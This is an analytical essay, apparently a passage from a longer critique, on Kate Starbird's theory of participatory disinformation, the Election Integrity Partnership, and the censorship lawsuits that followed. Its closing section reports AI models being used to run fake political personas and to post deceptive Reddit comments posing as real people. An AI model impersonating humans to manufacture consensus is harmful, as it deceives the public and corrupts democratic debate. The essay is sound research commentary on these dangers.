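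This story spread much as SharpieGate did, but the people who spread it differed in two ways. The neo-Nazi leader was not a confused voter, so "bottom-up" should not be taken to mean innocent. Many who passed the story on also treated it as a joke. Trump's running mate, JD Vance, acknowledged that it might "turn out to be false" but kept using it. In SharpieGate, the Arizona woman deleted her tweets when she learned that they were wrong, and someone who never cared whether the story was true would be unlikely to do that.

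Starbird also thinks audiences can change influencers. In *New Insights on Tech and the Crisis of Democracy* (Hendrix, 2025), a podcast interview, she said that people worry about influencers radicalising audiences but should also worry about audiences radicalising influencers. Influencers see within minutes which posts do well, and can give their followers more of the same. L's sudden growth shows how large the reward can be, but not that it changed her beliefs. The 2020 cases cover only days or weeks, which is too short a time to observe anyone becoming more extreme. To establish that audiences radicalise influencers, researchers would need to follow the same influencers for years and check whether their audiences became more extreme first.

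### Is the right different?

In her 2025 lecture, Starbird said that Republicans and Trump supporters spread far more false claims about the 2020 election, and that other research ties the pattern to right-wing populism in several countries, not to traditional conservatism. She attributes this to Democrats' continued reliance on established news organisations while the right built partisan outlets where audiences can participate. She allows that the left also has shared audiences and influencers, though they are less developed. She also suggested that a commitment to truth makes disinformation harder to spread, but this explanation is less useful because it nearly restates what it is meant to explain.

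The three cases from 2020 cannot settle this, since they all belong to a campaign on behalf of one candidate. A false story among Democrats during the same election allows a rough comparison. Democratic voters received threatening messages that appeared to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right group, and complained that the group was harassing them. Starbird told News Over Noise that Stanford researchers working with her team helped trace the messages to Iranian agents. A federal agency publicised the finding, and the episode soon faded.

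The story began much like SharpieGate. Voters sincerely reported something that had happened to them and explained it with a frame that matched their fears. The story then failed to grow, as Starbird would predict if nobody on the left had wanted to keep it going. But it also had an identifiable foreign author and a quick official rebuttal, and no Democrat needed it to overturn a result. A better test would follow fraud rumours among Democrats after an election they had lost, and measure how far influencers and party leaders adopted them.

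### Disinformation or propaganda?

Starbird now leans towards the term "participatory propaganda", which Alicia Wanless and Michael Berk had used in 2017. She explained on News Over Noise that it appeals to her partly because some participants do not believe what they share but are not exactly lying either. The claim suits their politics, and they do not care whether it is true. She calls such talk "bullshit", in the technical sense of speech that aims to persuade without regard to truth.

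The change of term concedes that researchers can't always prove intent. "Propaganda" covers all the cases here without requiring proof of what a politician knew, but to call a campaign disinformation, a researcher has to show that its content misleads and that somebody spread it on purpose. There is good evidence of this for the 2020 campaign as a whole. Prochaska and colleagues cite the congressional inquiry into 6 January, which found that Trump and his allies kept alleging fraud after their own staff had told them that the claims had no support. The evidence is weaker for SharpieGate alone, because Schlapp and Kirk may have believed what they posted. Many participants in the Springfield case are better described as indifferent to the truth than as deceitful.

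The drawback is that propaganda can then be true, and much ordinary campaigning would count as propaganda. A party that invites supporters to share their experiences of hospital waiting lists, then promotes the most striking ones, follows much the same steps as the fraud campaign. Starbird seems to accept this, since she ended her 2025 lecture by urging her listeners to use participatory methods themselves, with a commitment to truth. On that view, the cycle itself isn't wrong, and a critic of a campaign still has to show that its claims are false or its frame is misleading.

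Starbird and her collaborators still use the older term "participatory disinformation" for stories that public figures, influencers and ordinary people develop together, according to *From online rumors to participatory disinformation* (Pistorius, 2026), a university report on a recent keynote.

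## Objections about intent, effects and automation

### Whose intent counts?

Under Starbird's definition, the bathwater photograph that the neighbour in the flooded town posted in good faith is part of a disinformation campaign. Without the consultant, the same post by the same neighbour would not be part of any campaign. A critic can fairly object that this attaches a damaging word to honest speech because of a stranger's motives. Political exaggeration is common, so whoever decides which exaggerations form a "campaign" also gains some power over ordinary politics.

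Starbird can reply that the word describes the campaign, not the person. A historian can write that a newspaper article served a Soviet operation without calling the reporter a liar. In 2019, Starbird and colleagues called "unwitting agents" a problematic term and warned that talk of information operations can blur the differences between such operations and related activities such as advertising and public relations. They also saw that intent would be hard to prove, because operators can say they are only setting the record straight. A scholar who accuses them without evidence of intent risks legal trouble.

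This reply works when "disinformation" is used only as a description. It works less well when platforms act on the word, because removing a post silences its author whatever the word was meant to describe. In 2020 Starbird took part in a project that reported posts to platforms, and the objection became political.

### What the Election Integrity Partnership did

The idea for the Election Integrity Partnership came from four students whom Stanford had funded as interns at CISA, the federal agency that helps to protect election systems from cyberattacks. Local election officials had nobody to help them assess false claims about voting. According to the Partnership's *The Long Fuse* (2021), no federal agency had that job, and the First Amendment would probably have ruled out law enforcement action against claims by Americans. The Stanford Internet Observatory consulted CISA and assembled four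 research groups, including Starbird's centre at the University of Washington.

About 120 analysts worked in shifts, looking for misleading claims about how to vote, attempts to frighten voters away, encouragement of fraud, and unsupported claims that the result was illegitimate. They ignored claims about the candidates' character. They recorded each suspected case in a file called a "ticket", which outside groups, including government bodies, could also open. A manager then decided whether to show the ticket to a platform.

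The partnership handled 639 tickets within its scope and shared 363 of them with outside organisations. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that passed on reports from election officials, had filed 16% of the tickets. In December 2020 the researchers checked the 4,832 links in their tickets. Among the links they had reported, platforms had labelled 21% and put 1% behind a warning. Another 13% had disappeared, though the researchers could not tell whether the platform or the user had removed them. They could see no action on the remaining 65%.

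### The charge of censorship

In November 2023 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published a report subtitled "How the Federal Government Partnered with Universities to Censor Americans' Free Speech". A main exhibit was a July 2020 email from Graham Brookie, head of DFRLab, another of the partnership's four groups. As quoted by Fox News, Brookie wrote that he and his colleagues had just created the partnership "at the request of" CISA and its parent department, and were in weekly contact. The email gives CISA a larger role than the partnership's own history does, in which the students had the idea and CISA was consulted.

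The constitutional argument is serious. The government may not force a company to delete lawful speech, and it should not be able to escape that limit by getting a university to make the request. Some of the partnership's records support the critics' case. Government and platform staff both commented on the SharpieGate ticket, and analysts found an outside fact-check for only about 42% of the tickets. Some claims were impossible to check and some tickets concerned incitement to violence, but a person whose post the analysts reported might have expected more fact-checking.

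In May 2023 America First Legal, a conservative legal group, sued Starbird, her fellow researchers and their institutions, alleging that they had conspired with the government. It represented Jim Hoft, the founder of the Gateway Pundit, which had helped to spread the Sonoma photographs, and Jill Hines, a health activist in Louisiana. The defendants replied that the platforms had followed their own rules and judgement, and that nobody in the project had worked with the government to coerce them.

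Critics had also claimed that the project got 22 million tweets censored. Starbird's co-defendant DiResta (2026), in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, explains that this figure came from a count, made after the election, of tweets about the most viral rumours. She adds that nearly everything the platforms took down was a threat of violence, phishing or a fake official account. The published figures don't quite establish this. They show that phishing and fake official accounts were the tactics most likely to lead to removal, but these could still have been a minority of what the platforms removed.

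### What the courts decided

Hoft and Hines had also joined Missouri, Louisiana and three other people in suing federal officials. The lower courts ordered the officials to stop pressing platforms to suppress speech. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that order 6–3 because no plaintiff had shown standing to sue, which requires an injury that the defendant probably caused and that a court can remedy. The majority found that platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had begun restricting the plaintiffs' COVID-19 posts before the communications in dispute. It also accepted that officials had played a role in at least some moderation choices, but did not decide whether that role was lawful.

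In *Murthy Dissent*, which two other justices joined, Alito (2024) began with the trial judge's description of "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign" by senior officials. Alito's opening concerned the treatment of people with disfavoured views about COVID-19, so it is more relevant to the White House than to a university project about voting.

The case went back to the trial court, and after Donald Trump returned to office the Justice Department stopped defending the government's conduct. The parties settled in March 2026. Under the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree*, CISA, the Surgeon General and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may not threaten five named platforms with punishment to make them suppress the plaintiffs' protected posts, or dictate the platforms' moderation decisions. The terms last ten years and protect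 only the plaintiffs. Officials may still give platforms information and say that a post is wrong. The parties also agreed that speech does not lose its constitutional protection just because academics, or anyone else, call it "disinformation", which is consistent with Starbird's theory.

The two sides describe this settlement very differently. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* credits the case with uncovering more than 20,000 pages of documents about a censorship campaign. *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), from Senator Eric Schmitt's office, says the settlement "concludes" that the government censored protected speech. The decree quotes President Trump's statement that his predecessor's administration "trampled free speech rights", but the parties also wrote that the decree is not an admission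 about the facts or the law except where it explicitly says so.

DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, argues that by 2026 the government and the people suing it wanted the same account on record. She is an interested party, but the decrees' terms support her view that no court found a censorship regime. She also points out that the disputes over the 2020 election predate the Biden administration. Trump was president when CISA dealt with the partnership in autumn 2020.

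A July 2026 ruling bears more directly on Starbird. Judge Terry Doughty, who had issued the original order against the officials, dismissed the suit against the researchers for lack of standing. He did so without prejudice, so the plaintiffs may try again. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*, a commentary hostile to the plaintiffs, quotes the ruling at length. Doughty found 19 tickets involving the Gateway Pundit, and on some the researchers had recommended that platforms remove Hoft's posts. Platforms sometimes answered that a post broke no rule or that they had already labelled it. He found no evidence that anyone had reported Hines's post to Facebook. DiResta quotes him as agreeing that the evidence "confirmed the absence of any factual basis" for claiming that the researchers had coerced a platform.

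The charge of coercion against the researchers has therefore failed so far. A narrower complaint remains, which is that academics in regular contact with a federal agency recommended that companies take down posts by Americans, some of whom probably meant what they wrote. Someone could dislike this even while thinking it lawful, and even useful a few days before an election.

The partnership's analysts, however, decided what to report by asking whether a post misled people about voting and whether it broke a platform's rules, not by applying Starbird's campaign-level definition. A user can contest either of those judgments, but she could hardly contest a finding that her post served somebody else's strategy. A post's role in a campaign is therefore a poor reason to delete it, even though studying the whole campaign is a good way to explain how a false story grew.

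### Do the campaigns change minds?

Eady and colleagues (2023), writing in *Nature Communications*, tested whether the Internet Research Agency had changed American voters' views. They surveyed nearly 1,500 Twitter users more than once during the 2016 campaign and identified which of them could have seen the agency's posts in their feeds. Only 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans. Posts from American politicians and news organisations greatly outnumbered the agency's. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Such a study cannot rule out a small effect, but a large direct effect would be hard to reconcile with these results.

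A later experiment had a stronger design because it used random assignment. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, recruited about 35,000 users and paid some of them to stay off one of the two platforms for the six weeks before the vote. The effects on polarisation and belief in the election's legitimacy were close to zero, though deactivating Facebook may have reduced belief in misinformation somewhat. The experiment tested access to a whole platform rather than exposure to a particular campaign, and it ended at about the time the main stolen-election stories began to spread widely.

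Starbird and her co-authors had answered this kind of finding in advance. They argued in 2019 that researchers need to know what people did with a message as well as how many saw it. If an activist picks up a slogan from a Russian account and repeats it in her own words, Eady and colleagues would count her followers as having seen an American post. An operation might also change whom people follow, or what a group thinks it normal to say, without necessarily changing a vote within a few months. The 2019 paper quotes Bittman's remark that the results of the KGB's deceptions were "not statistically measurable".

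Starbird and colleagues concede that the effects may be minor. Without that concession, a defender could dismiss any result by saying that the study was too short or had measured the wrong thing. But they still don't name a finding that would change their minds.

The claim that ordinary people do much of a campaign's work is separate from the claim that their participation gives the campaign lasting power over networks, norms and identity. The first could be true even of a campaign that persuades nobody. Researchers could test the second by comparing communities that operators had entered with similar ones they had left alone, following both for several years. If the communities did not diverge, or if the differences vanished soon after a platform deleted the operators' accounts, that would count against the second claim.

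Starbird's theory could also be tested on the belief that fraud had compromised the 2020 election. In an October 2021 survey by NPR, PBS NewsHour and Marist, 75% of Republicans believed Trump's claims of such fraud, but the survey did not measure how much online rumours had added to what Trump said himself. If people who had reported or shared fraud stories gave up the belief as readily as similar people who had only heard Trump, participation would look much less important than Starbird supposes.

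### What the researchers could see

Starbird's evidence comes mainly from selected cases on Twitter, which was the easiest large platform to study. The Election Integrity Partnership found Twitter content in 77% of its tickets, Facebook content in 46%, and content from Parler, a platform popular with Trump supporters, in less than 5%. It warned against reading these figures as each platform's share of the problem, since Parler was harder to search. On election day, Twitter's limits on data collection also caused Starbird's team to miss about 30% of the tweets on SharpieGate, though the team recovered the most popular ones from retweets.

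Access has become much worse since then. In 2023 Twitter (now X) ended the free data access that academic studies had relied on. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for searching public Facebook posts, in August 2024. Stanford also shut down its Internet Observatory, after what DiResta describes as combined pressure from lawsuits, subpoenas and politics. The long studies that could test Starbird's claims about norms and identity are therefore harder to carry out than when she first called for them. Private groups and video platforms are even harder to study, and crowds there may not behave as they did on Twitter in 2020.

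### How much bots do

Neither of Starbird's 2019 publications compares how much bots and people contributed across many campaigns. In *The Spread of Low-Credibility Content by Social Bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) made a good case that bots mattered. They analysed 14 million tweets linking to 400,000 articles over ten months in 2016 and 2017. Likely bots were 6% of the accounts but posted 31% of the tweets that linked to unreliable sources. These accounts were especially active just after an article appeared, before it went viral. They also often mentioned users with large followings, a form of trading up that the Arizona voters later did by hand.

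These percentages depend on Botometer, a program that uses an account's behaviour to estimate how likely it is to be automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, tested it on accounts already known to be human or automated. It misclassified many, and an account's score could change over time. This matters for Starbird's cases because committed activists who post all day, such as the keenest critics of the White Helmets, can look automated.

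Bots also do not explain why false stories spread further than true ones. In *The Spread of True and False News Online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) found that bots spread true and false stories at about the same rate, and that false stories still travelled further after they removed the bots from their data. They also relied on automatic bot detection. The safest reading is that bots can help a story spread early on, but its later growth depends mostly on people.

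### When software can join the crowd

Most earlier bots repeated or forwarded material. A language model can maintain a consistent persona for months, use details from earlier conversations and answer objections in local slang. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026) that one operator could run thousands of such personas that would enter communities, adjust to their reactions and create a false impression of agreement. Their article is mainly a forecast, but parts of it have already happened.

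In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used its model Claude to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each should like or share a post. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. The same month, the moderators of a Reddit debating forum revealed that researchers linked to the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there. The forum's users had argued for months with the accounts, some of which claimed to belong to a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

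These cases show that software can imitate participants, which is different from recruiting real ones. Much of what the crowd contributed in 2020 required real people. The Arizona voters had been to the polls and could photograph their ballots, sign statements for a law firm and stand outside the county election office. Software can fake the photograph and perhaps the complaint, but it cannot testify or attend a protest.

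Fake participants may still recruit real ones. If forty fake accounts posing as neighbours complain about their tap water, a real neighbour may post a photo of her own. The Internet Research Agency paid staff to work in this way, and language models make the method far cheaper. Starbird's theory would still describe a campaign that recruited real people like this, although fewer of its participants would be human. If simulated crowds proved effective without drawing in real people, her claim that effective campaigns depend on diverse human participants would be wrong. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need more than engagement figures. They would have to find out whether real people began to add evidence and arguments of their own.

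Distinguishing people from automated accounts will be difficult. Starbird's team read profiles and posts and still failed to recognize some of the Russian trolls, and a language model can produce years of plausible posts about an invented person's daily life. Researchers who find an active crowd on a platform today therefore need evidence from outside the posts, such as interviews or the platform's account records, before concluding that its members are people.
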